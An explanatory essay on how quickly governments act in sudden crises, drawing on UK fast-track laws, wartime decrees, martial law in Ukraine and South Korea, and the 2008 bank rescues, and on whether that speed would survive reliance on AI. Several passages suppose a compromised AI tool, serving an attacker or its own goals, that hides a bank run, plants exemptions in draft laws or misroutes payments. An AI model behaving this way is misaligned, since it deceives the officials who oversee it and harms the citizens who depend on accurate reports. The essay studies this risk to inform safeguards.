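# How fast governments act in sudden crises, and whether that speed would survive dependence on compromised AI

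## The question and the terms it needs

An emergency measure is a law, decree or commitment of public money that a government adopts quickly in response to a sudden shock. Most lawmaking is deliberately slow, because committees take evidence, members propose amendments, and in many countries a second chamber reviews the text. In wars, the bank failures of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments skipped much of that process and acted within days.

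Those episodes bear on an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). If an AI system, or somebody using one, set off a sudden disaster, a pessimist would fear that the damage would spread faster than any government could respond. An optimist can answer that societies can adapt quickly to an AI-driven crisis because governments have acted within days before. That answer has considerable support, since it rests on what governments have done and not on forecasts about machines, but it holds only to the extent that the next emergency resembles the old ones in whatever made governments fast. One possible difference is that officials may come to rely on AI to see what is happening, decide what to do and carry out the decision, and that AI may be part of the emergency.

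Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the worry behind that objection in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states have served their citizens tolerably well largely because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that AI able to fill those roles would remove the need. In the milder of the two outcomes they sketch for government, elected politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and even what the existing law is. AI systems also carry out much of the work, and anybody who wants to review an AI system's decision may need more AI to do it. They expect states to move this way willingly, because AI could put new regulations into force almost instantly and because rival states will be doing the same, so dependence might well make a government faster in ordinary times. They argue that people may not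 notice and stop the process, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and may defeat the usual means of correcting course. Their argument is conceptual, and it concerns a slow loss of influence that needs no attacker and involves no sudden crisis. Applying it to an emergency requires the further assumption that, when the crisis comes, the AI in the ministry is serving somebody else's ends, or its own.

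### Recognising, deciding, delivering

An acute crisis is a sudden event whose harm will grow within days or weeks unless a government acts. Bank runs and fast-spreading viruses are examples. An ageing population is not an acute crisis, even if the eventual harm is large, because it makes little difference whether a parliament acts this week or next year. The slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is not one either, so a government's quick action in acute crises is poor evidence of how well it would handle that loss.

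The time a government takes to respond to an acute crisis has three parts. Recognition time runs from the start of the crisis until those with power to act accept that it is one. Decision time runs from then until a law, order or decree has legal force. Delivery time runs from then until the measure takes effect in practice, for example when money reaches a bank account or a computer system is switched off. Recognition depends on information reaching ministers and on ministers believing it. Decision depends on votes, drafting and legal authority. Delivery depends on staff, payment systems and a correct list of who should get what.

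Economists have long divided delay in much the same way. Milton Friedman, in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), split the time it takes to offset an economic disturbance into the lag between the need for action and the recognition of the need, the lag between recognition and action, and the lag between action and its effects. He was arguing for automatic rules and against discretionary policy, in which officials judge each case as it comes. He feared that the lags might be so long and variable that help would often arrive after the economy had recovered by itself, which would make the swings worse. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), a Brookings paper that appraised the case against activist policy, quoted Friedman's three lags word for word among the critics' charges.

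Later economists divided the lags into "inside" and "outside" ones. *The Case Against the Case Against Discretionary Fiscal Policy* (2004), by the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, defines the inside lag as the delay between recognising the need for a policy and promulgating it, and the outside lag as the time between a change of policy and its effects on the economy. Other writers start the inside lag at the shock itself, so that it includes the time taken to recognise the need. An economics text from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses "implementation lag" for the delay between recognising a problem and enacting a policy. That is the time taken to decide, though the term could be mistaken for the time taken to carry the policy out.

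| Interval | Begins | Ends | Nearest term in economics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition time | Start of the crisis | Those with power to act accept it | Recognition lag |
| Decision time | Acceptance | Law, order or decree has legal force | Inside lag, as Blinder defines it |
| Delivery time | Legal force | Measure takes effect on the ground | No exact match |

Delivery has no exact match because economists have mostly split it between the other two. Friedman counted the work of informing taxpayers and printing new forms as part of the lag between recognition and action. Blinder's inside lag ends when the government promulgates a policy, yet he includes in it the weeks in which the US tax agency changes its withholding schedules and sends out rebate cheques. The outside lag continues well after a cheque arrives. Blinder reproduces an estimate of how US output responded to the 1975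 tax rebate, in which the effect peaks five or six quarters after the rebate. Judged by when its effect peaks, almost no economic measure is fast. For an acute crisis it makes more sense to stop at delivery, since the question is whether the state's own machinery worked, not what households then do with the money.

Friedman also guessed, in an analysis he called "highly conjectural", that the measures quickest to take are the slowest to work. A central bank can buy or sell bonds at once, but this affects the economy indirectly, through interest rates and the assets people hold. Government purchases of goods and services take longest to arrange, but then put people to work almost immediately. If he was right, a short decision time may be followed by a long wait for results.

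### Where the clock starts

In an invented case, depositors begin pulling their money out of a bank on day 0. On day 20 the finance minister accepts that this is a crisis. Parliament passes a rescue law on day 25, and it has legal force that evening. On day 40 the first payment reaches depositors. Recognition took 20 days, decision 5 and delivery 15, so the length of the response depends on which of these stages are counted.

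| Clock starts | Clock stops | Length of the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minister accepts the crisis (day 20) | Law in force (day 25) | 5 days |
| Run begins (day 0) | Law in force (day 25) | 25 days |
| Run begins (day 0) | First payment (day 40) | 40 days |

All three answers are true. The minister will probably give the first in speeches, and a depositor who had rent to pay on day 30 will give the last. A claim that a government "acted within five days" is of little use until the reader knows which period it refers to, because the shortest period leaves out seven-eighths of the longest.

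The choice matters more when harm compounds. Suppose losses stand at 1 million on day 0 and double every five days until the payment arrives. They reach 16 million when the minister accepts that there is a crisis, 32 million when the law takes force and 256 million on day 40. So 224 million of the final loss comes after the law is in force. On these assumptions, saving five days at any stage halves the final loss, but the decision stage has only five days to save, compared with 20 in recognition and 15 in delivery. Real cases are messier, partly because a believable promise to pay might stop the run earlier.

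The starting point is often hard to pinpoint, even afterwards. According to LibreTexts' *Problems and Controversies of Monetary Policy*, the American recession of 1990–1991 began in July 1990, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets monetary policy at the US central bank, noticed a slowing only in late October. Recognition therefore took three months or more, even though watching for recessions is part of the institution's job. Recessions develop more slowly than bank runs, so the figure does not carry over to acute crises, but it does show that experts with good data can be late to recognize a problem.

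It is also unclear whose recognition should count. Blinder raises the question in a parenthesis, "(by whom?)", and the answer affects how to read his main example. In 1968 the United States raised income taxes with a temporary surcharge, to cool an economy that spending on the Vietnam War had overheated. Blinder counts a delay of two and a half years, starting in late 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were already urging a tax rise. Johnson resisted until the middle of 1967. If recognition means acceptance by somebody with power to act, then about a year and a half of the delay was recognition time, and Congress accounts for the remaining year or so. (Blinder's footnote gives Congress about 18 months, which does not fit his own total.) But Johnson may also have seen the problem early and disliked the remedy, in which case the same year and a half was decision time. The dates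 alone can't show which it was, because that depends on what he believed.

In the invented case, a junior bank examiner might have written an accurate memo on day 3. The delay would still last until day 20, because the examiner had no authority to order action. A government's tools for sorting and summarising information matter most during those seventeen days.

### Legislatures and executives

Legislative action needs a vote, while executive action is what a president, minister, regulator or central bank can order under authority they already have. To act quickly, a legislature can use fast-track legislation, meaning a bill that it passes by shortening or skipping the usual stages of scrutiny. The executive looks for a standing power, which is legal authority that the legislature granted before the crisis and that can be used at once.

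Central banks are the textbook example of a standing power. The Federal Reserve's FOMC meets eight times a year, its members can confer by telephone between meetings, and once they agree on a change the bank can start buying or selling bonds immediately. Blinder thinks the long political delays in Congress may be the best argument against using taxes and spending to steady the economy, at least in the United States. He expects the worst delays when one party holds the White House and another holds Congress, and shorter ones in a parliamentary system with strict party discipline, such as Britain's. But he reports that in the recession of 1974–1975 the delay came from Presidents Nixon and Ford, who were late to propose anything, and that Congress then moved quickly.

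Comparing the two routes by decision time alone is a little unfair to legislatures. An order under a standing power may take an hour, but the legislature debated the statute behind it before the crisis, perhaps for years. Legislatures could go further and decide everything in advance. In 1959, as Blinder recalls, the economist Richard Musgrave proposed that Congress legislate beforehand both the form of a tax or spending change and the trigger for it, such as a fall in national output. Friedman's automatic rules are similar, and he pointed out that they have no recognition lag.

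Such a rule needs accurate data on its trigger. A minister who doubts a number can call someone to check it, but a rule that starts payments when output falls by a set amount will start them if a false figure shows that fall, and fail to start them if a false figure hides it. So the arrangements that shorten recognition and decision the most also depend most on the systems that supply their data.

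### Tools that stop and tools that mislead

Those systems can go wrong in two ways that call for different responses.

- An unavailable tool is a system that has visibly stopped working. Example: the benefits ministry's payment system shows an error message and pays nobody.
- A compromised tool is a system that still appears to work but serves an attacker's ends, or its own, instead of its users'. Example: the payment system reports every transfer as complete while it sends some of the money to accounts that an intruder has added.

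The words "or its own" are needed for AI systems, which may acquire goals in training that their developers did not intend, and may pursue them without an intruder. An ordinary program has no goals of its own, so only an intruder can turn it against its users.

When a tool is unavailable, staff notice at once and turn to a fallback, another way of doing the same work, such as paper forms, extra clerks or a second supplier. The time they lose depends on how good the fallback is. Staff keep using a compromised tool because they see no reason to switch to the fallback.

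Suppose that the ministry in the bank run example uses an AI system to summarise bank supervisors' reports. If the system breaks, officials read the reports themselves, more slowly. If somebody has compromised it so that it plays down the withdrawals, the minister might accept that there is a crisis on day 30 instead of day 20. Parliament still takes 5 days and the payments still take 15, so the money arrives on day 50, by which time the losses have doubled twice more, to 1,024 million. Timing only parliament would miss this delay, because parliament takes 5 days in both cases.

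A compromised tool can also do harm in the later stages without slowing anything. If it helps draft the rescue law, it might insert an exemption that benefits an attacker, and fast-track procedure removes much of the reading that would have caught it. If it holds the list of depositors, the payments can go out on time to the wrong people. In both cases, a short decision or delivery time doesn't show that the response was sound, and speed may make matters worse, since a slower government would have had more chances to notice the problem.

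Once officials suspect that a system is compromised, they can switch it off, which leaves them with an unavailable tool instead of a compromised one. That is usually an improvement if the suspicion is justified and a fallback exists. But an attacker can also disable a sound system by making officials doubt it enough to switch it off. A ministry that has no fallback and begins to suspect its payment system on day 26 has to choose between trusting it and paying nobody.

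## Emergency laws and wartime decrees

A bill, or draft law, spends most of its time in the British Parliament waiting between stages. The House of Commons and the House of Lords each take it through a formal first reading, a debate on its principle (second reading), a committee stage that works through the text and proposed amendments, a report stage for further amendments, and a final third reading. According to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, the Commons normally leaves two weeks before second reading, about ten days before committee and another week before report. The Lords leaves two weekends before second reading, 14 days before committee, another 14 before report and three sitting days before third reading. These gaps add up to roughly ten weeks, on top of the days of debate, and give lawyers time to read the clauses and outside groups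 time to write to members. A government in a hurry removes most of the gaps and shortens the stages.

### Passing a British law in one day

On Saturday 12 April 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let ministers take control of the blast furnaces at British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told members of Parliament that the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, meant to stop buying raw materials, which would have closed the furnaces for good. Parallel Parliament's *All 16 Parliamentary debates on 12th Apr 2025* (2025) reproduces the official record of the day's debates.

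1. Recall. Members had left for Easter, so the government asked the Speaker of the Commons to bring them back. The Lords returned too, since both chambers must pass a bill.
2. Publication. The government put the bill online that morning. Alex Burghart, speaking for the opposition, complained that MPs had it only 90 minutes before the sitting opened at 11 am.
3. The timetable. At 11:04 the Leader of the House, Lucy Powell, moved a "business of the House" motion, which replaces the normal rules for a single bill. Her motion ended all the Commons stages at 2 pm, made the whole House the committee, let clerks accept amendments before second reading, and allowed only ministers to propose changes to the timetable. MPs agreed to it after two short speeches.
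4. The Commons stages. Reynolds opened second reading at 11:10, and MPs had until noon to submit amendments. At 2 pm the Speaker could put only the remaining questions to the House, with no more debate.
5. The Lords. Standing Order 44, a rule that the House of Lords Library dates to 1715, forbids peers to take two stages of a bill on one day. At 12:05, as Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 12th Apr 2025* (2025) records, Lord Kennedy of Southwark moved a motion dealing with that rule. Peers then debated the government's proposals while the Commons was still working on the bill.
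6. Royal assent. The Commons suspended its sitting and waited. It resumed to hear that the Lords had agreed to the bill "without amendment", as Parallel Parliament (2025) shows, and the Speaker announced that the King had given his assent. Under the Royal Assent Act 1967 an announcement to each House is enough to complete a law.

The government can do most of this because it controls the Commons timetable and normally has a majority there. It has neither in the Lords, where a majority of peers can refuse to set Standing Order 44 aside. So a one-day law in Britain depends on the opposition cooperating even when it is critical. Burghart accused ministers of making "a total pig's breakfast" of the affair but let the motion through.

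The one-day figure leaves out the time the government took to recognise the crisis, and the two parties disagreed about how long that was. Reynolds said Jingye's intentions had become clear "over the past few days". Burghart said anyone who had followed the story for months could see it coming, and that a local MP had raised it on the Monday and Tuesday of that week, when the House was sitting. If Burghart was right, Parliament's speed on Saturday made up for a delay that ministers had caused.

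The rush also affected what the law covered. Reynolds told MPs that a bill naming British Steel would have been a "hybrid" bill, which goes through a slower procedure because it singles out particular private interests. He therefore proposed powers over steel companies in general, though he had one company in mind. He left public ownership for later because he thought it too complicated for a one-day sitting.

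Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020, which ran to more than 300 pages, in six days. Ministers introduced it on 19 March 2020, and according to the House of Lords Library, the Commons finished with it by 23 March and the Lords by 25 March. The Act limited civil liberties and gave ministers wide powers to make further rules, which the Lords Constitution Committee accepted was justified by the pandemic. Ministers made England's first lockdown rules on 26 March under an existing power in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, so the most drastic order of that spring did not depend on the emergency law.

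### The American shortcuts

The executive doesn't control the timetable of the US Congress, and congressional leaders need much broader agreement to hurry. In the House of Representatives, the usual shortcut is suspension of the rules. A single vote suspends the rules and passes the bill, and it needs a two-thirds majority of those voting. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes, and nobody can offer amendments from the floor. On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House used this procedure to declare war on Japan. Jeannette Rankin of Montana tried to object, but the Speaker told her that no objection was in order. She cast the only vote against, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the declaration that afternoon.

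The Senate relies on unanimous consent. A senator asks the Senate to take up a bill and pass it at once, and the presiding officer asks whether anybody objects. If nobody does, the bill can pass in under a minute without a recorded vote. If one senator objects, the request fails, and the senator need not give a reason.

The majority leader can still pass the bill more slowly through cloture, which limits debate if 60 of the 100 senators vote for it. Senators must file a petition, let a day pass before the vote, and then allow up to 30 hours of further debate. An opponent can make them do this twice, on the motion to take up the bill and on the bill itself. A single senator can therefore make a one-minute passage take a week or so, but can't stop a bill that 60 colleagues support and will spend the time on.

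Under these rules, how fast Congress acts depends on how much its members agree. Almost all members supported war with Japan, but the 2008 bank rescue divided both parties, and the House voted down the first version even though both parties' leaders had backed it.

### What British governments have hurried, and why

Most bills that British governments fast-track have little to do with disasters. The best evidence is *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, which opened its inquiry after Parliament had rushed through three bills in about sixteen months. The committee found hardly any earlier research on the subject.

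An appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists 49 fast-track bills, all but one from 1974 or later. The Commons dealt with nearly every bill in a single day, while the time taken in the Lords varied more.

| Reason the government gave | Bills | Example | Time from second to third reading in the Lords |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern Ireland's peace process and devolution | 9 | Northern Ireland (St Andrews Agreement) Bill 2007 | One day |
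| Mistake or doubt in existing law | 7 | Caravans Bill 1990 | Over five weeks |
| Borrowing limits and other funding | 7 | Iron and Steel (Borrowing Powers) Bill 1981 | Three days |
| Court judgment | 6 | Importation of Milk Bill 1983 | One day |
| Economic crisis | 4 | Banking (Special Provisions) Bill 2008 | Two days |
| Terrorism | 4 | Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill 1974 | One day |
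| International agreement | 4 | Zimbabwe Bill 1980 | One day |
| Budget or autumn statement | 2 | Car Tax (Abolition) Bill 1992 | One day |
| Public concern | 2 | Dangerous Dogs Bill 1991 | Usual intervals |
| Forthcoming event | 2 | Sporting Events (Control of Alcohol etc.) Bill 1985 | One week |
| Industrial action in prisons | 1 | Imprisonment (Temporary Provisions) Bill 1980 | One day |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | 1 | Elections Bill 2001 | Last three stages in one day |

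At most ten of the 49 hurried bills on the list responded to an acute crisis, even counting every economic, terrorism, prison and foot-and-mouth bill. The Lords spent one day on new powers against terrorism after the Birmingham pub bombings, and one day on import rules for long-life milk after a ruling by the European Court of Justice. Parliament can pass a law in a day whenever its members don't object, which gives moderate reason to hope that it will do so again. But the list includes only bills that governments chose to hurry, so it can't show how often a country needed a law within days and no minister asked for one.

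Six of the bills went through the Commons in one day and then had a normal passage in the Lords, which suggests that some of the claimed urgency was not real. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer who gave evidence, agreed that such cases cast doubt on claims of urgency. The committee offered other explanations, such as the government's weaker control over the Lords timetable. The Dangerous Dogs Bill began in June, and getting it through the Commons quickly left the Lords enough time before the summer break. Eric Metcalfe of JUSTICE, a human rights organisation, could not recall Parliament refusing a government's request to fast-track a bill in the previous 20 or 30 years.

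The committee recommended that the minister make the case for fast-tracking a bill in a statement to the Lords that answers eight questions. It did not try to define when haste is acceptable. The minister should explain why the bill needs the fast track, justify each part of it, and say whether existing law would be enough, how ministers have made as much time as possible for scrutiny, and whether outside groups and parliamentary committees have been able to comment. The minister should also say whether the bill has a sunset clause and what arrangements exist to review the law. The committee wanted a presumption in favour of a sunset clause in every fast-track bill and a review within one year, or two at most.

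The government accepted some of the committee's recommendations. It agreed to explain the need for speed both in a statement and in the notes that accompany a bill, which the committee welcomed (UK Parliament, *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations*, 2010). But it still decided on sunset clauses case by case, which the committee had specifically called an insufficient safeguard. In the steel debate of April 2025, Baroness Laing of Elderslie, by then a member of the committee, told peers that ministers had left some of the eight questions unanswered (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions to the Steel Industry*, 2025).

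### Handing over the power to make decrees

A government at war has to issue hundreds of orders, about ports, railways, food, spies and blackouts, and no legislature can vote on each one. Instead, the legislature usually passes one enabling law that lets ministers make rules with the force of law. Britain passed such laws three times in the world wars, and ministers made the rules mostly through Orders in Council, which the monarch approves on their advice.

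| Law | Passage | First regulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence of the Realm Act 1914 | Introduced 7 August, royal assent 8 August, four days after Britain declared war | 12 August |
| Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 | All stages and royal assent on 24 August, ten days before Britain declared war | 25 August |
| Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 | All stages and royal assent on 22 May, as German forces advanced through France | 22 May |

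Parliament passed the 1914 Act in two days, and the text was very short. It let the government make regulations for public safety and the defence of the realm for as long as the war lasted, and it let courts-martial try civilians for some breaches of those regulations. Passing it so quickly meant revising it soon after, because the text was too narrow for what ministers wanted. Parliament widened it before the end of August and replaced both versions in November with a longer consolidating Act.

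Officials had prepared more thoroughly for other measures. In the years before 1914 the Committee of Imperial Defence, a body of ministers, officers and civil servants, compiled a "War Book" setting out what each department should do when war came, with telegrams and orders ready to send. Officials had also drafted the Aliens Restriction Act in advance, and Parliament passed it through all its stages on 5 August 1914, the first full day of the war.

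Between the wars, British officials drafted a code of defence regulations and the bill that would authorise them, so the first regulations of 1939 appeared one day after the Act was passed. The Act let ministers make any regulation they thought necessary or expedient for public safety, public order, the conduct of the war or essential supplies, and these regulations could override existing Acts of Parliament. In 1940 Parliament extended these powers to people's labour and property. On the same day, the government made Regulation 58A, which let the Minister of Labour direct anybody to do any work.

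The 1939 Act kept two checks on ministers. It would expire after a year unless both Houses asked for its renewal, and either House could vote to annul a regulation. The threat of annulment had some effect on Regulation 18B, which ministers made at the start of September 1939 to let the home secretary detain people without trial. MPs attacked the regulation in a debate at the end of October, two months into the war, and the government replaced it with a tighter version. The courts later interpreted that version so generously to the government that it protected detainees very little, but the Commons had at least forced ministers to reconsider.

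These episodes show that an emergency law can take far longer to draft than to pass. The 1939 text took years to write and a day to enact. The 1914 Defence of the Realm Act had much less preparation, and Parliament had to keep fixing it. Parliament passed a law in one day in 1914, 1939 and 1940 without computers, and did so again in 2025. Computers were therefore not necessary for that speed, and a parliament that lost them could presumably go back to paper and a show of hands. It would still need ministers and officials to tell it truthfully what it was voting on.

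Ukraine also had its legal framework ready. Its constitution lets the president impose martial law and gives parliament two days to approve the decree, and a 2015 statute lists what the authorities may then do, including curfews, requisitions and limits on movement. Russian forces invaded before dawn on 24 February 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky decreed martial law from 5:30 that morning, and parliament approved it the same day, so the government had full emergency powers within hours of the invasion. It helped that the danger had been building for weeks and that parliament had approved a milder state of emergency the previous evening.

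Ukraine's first martial law decree lasted 30 days. Parliament has renewed it many times, usually for 90 days, and was still doing so in 2025. Ukrainian law forbids elections under martial law, so members who vote for a renewal also prolong their own time in office. A country under invasion has good reasons not to hold an election, and the renewals have had broad support. Still, a time limit is a weaker check when the people who can extend it benefit from doing so.

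### A decree undone in six hours

A legislature can take emergency powers away just as quickly, as South Korea's did in December 2024. At about 10:30 pm on 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of paralysing the government. His military command then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Members hurried to the building, some climbing its fence, while soldiers tried to take control of it. At about 1 am, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon announced at about 4:30 am that he would comply.

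In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law two and a half hours after the president declared it, and he agreed to lift it about six hours after the declaration. Article 77 of the constitution made this possible by requiring the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members (151 of 300) demands it. The procedure needs no court ruling or second chamber.

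The result was closer than the unanimous vote suggests. If soldiers had kept out 40 more members, the remaining 150 would have been one short of a majority. The Assembly also recognized the threat immediately, because martial law has to be public to work and the whole country learned of it at once from the man who declared it. The victims of a quieter seizure of power would not have that advantage.

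### What haste costs

Critics of fast-track lawmaking say that it produces badly written law, that it gives ministers too much power, and that ministers keep this power after the crisis ends. The evidence is stronger for some of these criticisms than for others.

Bad drafting is the most common complaint about rushed laws, but it has the weakest support. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the Lords inquiry that rushed law is "invariably bad", but its witness, Steven Durno, could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act as an example. The Commons timetable for that act had the committee stage running until 3 am and the remaining stages finishing by 4 am. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, blamed poor drafting for the many court cases that followed. Kenneth Baker, the home secretary who introduced the act, replied that it worked until later amendments ruined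 it. John McEldowney, a law professor, conceded that it is hard to prove that the amount of scrutiny affects the quality of a law.

Rushed laws are likely to contain mistakes, though the inquiry had no fair test of this, which would compare them with slower laws on similar subjects. The Clerk of the Commons told the committee that the chance of error rises with speed, and the people best placed to catch errors have less time to do so. The European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020, which put the trade deal with the EU into British law, went through both Houses in a day. The chair of the Constitution Committee said in a UK Parliament statement that members had received the bill less than 24 hours beforehand and could not do their normal assessment.

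Some hurried laws turn out to be useless. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, Parliament took two days to pass a law that let courts hear a senior police officer's opinion that a defendant belonged to a banned group. Ten years later the chief prosecutor for England and Wales could find no prosecution that had used this provision, and his counterpart in Northern Ireland knew of no case in which police had been willing to disclose the intelligence behind such an opinion. The same law created an offence of conspiring to commit crimes abroad, which the prime minister, Tony Blair, openly described as a long-held plan. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that officials find the temptation to add such items "nearly irresistible". That temptation seems to have persisted. WiredGov's *Business and Planning Bill illustrates challenges of fast-track law-making* (2020)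 reports that the committee objected that year to permanent changes in a bill that ministers were rushing through because of the pandemic.

The complaint about ministerial power has better support, because the text of the laws is evidence for it. *Anything but Ironclad*, by the legal researcher Tasneem Ghazi, examines the five-page Steel Industry Act. If a steel company is about to stop using an asset, the minister may direct it to keep using it, and may do anything with the asset that the company could do. A direction is not legislation, so Parliament does not debate or approve it, but disobeying one is a crime. Two Lords committees have called rules of this sort "disguised" legislation.

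Reynolds defended his powers on the grounds that he had asked Parliament for them. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make emergency regulations when serious damage threatens, and he said his bill broadly copied its effect. He preferred to get the consent of both Houses rather than argue that the steel dispute met the Act's threshold, which was more open than stretching an existing power to fit. But regulations under the 2004 Act lapse after 30 days, and his powers had no end date.

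Administrative Law Matters' *Some Notes on Emergency Legislation* describes a 2016 report by a New Zealand parliamentary committee on the laws that followed the Canterbury earthquakes. The committee rejected a general emergency statute on the British model because it thought that a law covering every possible disaster would be unacceptably broad, and that parliament had shown it could write a specific one quickly. It recommended that each new law list the Acts that ministers may override, require renewal at least every three years, and have a panel led by a retired judge review each order before ministers make it. This arrangement works only if parliament can meet and get an accurate account of the disaster, as it could after the earthquakes.

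The strongest evidence concerns emergency powers that outlast their crisis. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and it would have lapsed after six months without renewal. Ministers and MPs renewed it in one form or another for a quarter of a century, then moved many of its provisions into the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. Some of Britain's wartime controls also outlasted the war. Parliament let the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939 expire in early 1946 but carried many of the controls on supplies over into new laws, and food rationing continued until 1954. Governments also use emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the original crisis. Part 2 of the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a response to the September 11 attacks, later let the government freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank.

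A sunset clause alone doesn't solve the problem, since the 1974 Act had one. Brice Dickson, a human rights lawyer who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought the renewals only looked like a check. Debates were short, and MPs got little evidence of how the police had used the powers. Lord Baker, the former home secretary, valued the yearly debate even though Parliament always approved renewal. The form of the vote matters too. Under the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, MPs could accept or reject another year of control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects without a trial, but could not amend them. The lawyers Alexander Horne and Clive Walker, quoted in Administrative Law Matters, argued that this left an opposition that disliked the orders with no realistic alternative to offer.

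A sunset clause in one emergency law can cause Parliament to rush the next. JUSTICE complained that the government pushed the 2005 Act through in 17 days to meet a deadline set by its own emergency law of 2001, and the two Houses finished it in a sitting of about 36 hours. The sunset clause in the emergency banking law of February 2008 worked better. It obliged ministers to bring in a full replacement, which the Lords had almost three months to consider.

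The steel law had no sunset clause, so what followed can be compared with what would have happened under one. Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025) records that in the Lords, Lord Hunt of Wirral proposed limiting the powers to one year. Instead of amendments, ministers promised an update to Parliament every four sitting weeks and a fuller debate before October, according to Ghazi. Reynolds said he did not want the powers "a minute longer than is necessary". The Lords held a debate on 23 October, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025).

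The powers in the 2025 Act lasted well over a year. MPs were considering its repeal only in June 2026, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. The government took British Steel into public ownership under a new Act on 16 July, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government brings British Steel into public ownership to protect UK steelmaking*. Lord Hunt's amendment would have ended the powers on 12 April 2026, three months before nationalisation, unless ministers had returned to Parliament and argued for more time. That would have taken an afternoon and given peers a second look at a bill that some MPs had read for ten minutes. The 2026 Act does have a sunset provision, and the Lords amended it so that ministers can extend it only in limited steps, according to Westminster Brief.

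A sunset clause ends an emergency power even if nobody has noticed a problem with it, whereas review panels, committees and annulment votes help only after somebody has. This makes it especially useful against undiscovered flaws, including any that a compromised AI drafting tool put into the text. The protection lasts until the renewal vote. If MPs then rely on the same tool for figures on how the power has worked, they will probably renew it.

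## The 2008 bank rescues

The American rescue of 2008 began under powers Congress had granted in the 1930s. The Bush administration asked for a new law only when those powers could no longer supply enough money. Each step under the old powers took about a day. The new law took two weeks to pass, and the first payments under it took almost four more weeks.

The crisis began with risky American mortgages. Lenders sold them on, banks bundled the repayments into securities, and other firms sold what amounted to insurance against default. House prices peaked in 2005–2006. As borrowers stopped paying, lenders could no longer tell which firms held the losses and became reluctant to lend to any of them. Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, note that a crisis of confidence is enough to destroy a financial system, because banks make long-term loans with money their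 creditors can demand back at once. Such a crisis can therefore get much worse in a day, and a government can sometimes end one by making a promise.

### Six weeks in the United States

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. That evening the credit-rating agencies downgraded AIG, the country's largest insurer, so it owed billions of dollars in collateral to firms it had insured against mortgage losses. At 9 pm the next day the Federal Reserve (2008) announced a two-year loan of up to $85 billion, secured on all of AIG's assets, in return for a 79.9 percent government stake in the company. The Fed relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a 1932 clause that let it lend to firms other than banks in emergencies. AIG drew $37 billion almost immediately, although the formal credit agreement is dated 22 September.

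The clause authorised only loans. Posner and Vermeule consider the deal a purchase in substance, though they think a court might have accepted the Federal Reserve's reading of the law. The loan was also too small, and the one-day rescue needed two more rounds within ten weeks. The Federal Reserve authorised up to $37.8 billion more on 8 October, and the Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG's shares on 25 November.

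On 16 September the panic also reached money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and try to keep each share worth exactly $1. Many savers treat them like bank accounts. The Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, and its share price fell to 97 cents. According to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study, investors withdrew $439 billion from money market funds between 10 September and 1 October, including funds safer than Reserve Primary.

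Treasury officials sent President George W. Bush a proposal on 18 September. He approved it the next day, and the Treasury announced that it would guarantee the value of shares in any money market fund that paid a fee. *Treasury Announces Guaranty Program for Money Market Funds* cites the Gold Reserve Act of 1934 as the legal basis. That act had created the Exchange Stabilization Fund to steady the dollar against foreign currencies, and nobody had used the fund for anything like this. Its $50 billion equaled about 1.4 percent of the roughly $3.5 trillion money market fund industry. The officials were betting that the money market funds were short of cash rather than insolvent.

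The details took longer, and the programme opened on 29 September, ten days after the announcement. Bush signed a new approval that day to replace the first one (White House, *Memorandum for the Secretary of the Treasury*, 2008). The guarantee covered only money that was already in the funds on 19 September, so that savers would not pull cash out of banks to get it. A fund had to shut down before it could claim. No fund ever claimed, and the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees.

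The government apparently got most of the benefit before the programme was operating, because investors reacted to the announcement. But the Federal Reserve announced its own support for the funds on the same day, and scholars still disagree about which measure stopped the run.

### The request to Congress

Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, went to Congress on the evening of Thursday 18 September to ask for $700 billion. Swagel (2009), who had been the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, traces the request to the run on money market funds, which had frozen the market where companies borrow for a few weeks at a time. *US Treasury Proposal Regarding Troubled Assets*, a client note by the law firm Davis Polk, says the draft bill reached Congress on Saturday 20 September, while Posner and Vermeule say it arrived a day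 earlier.

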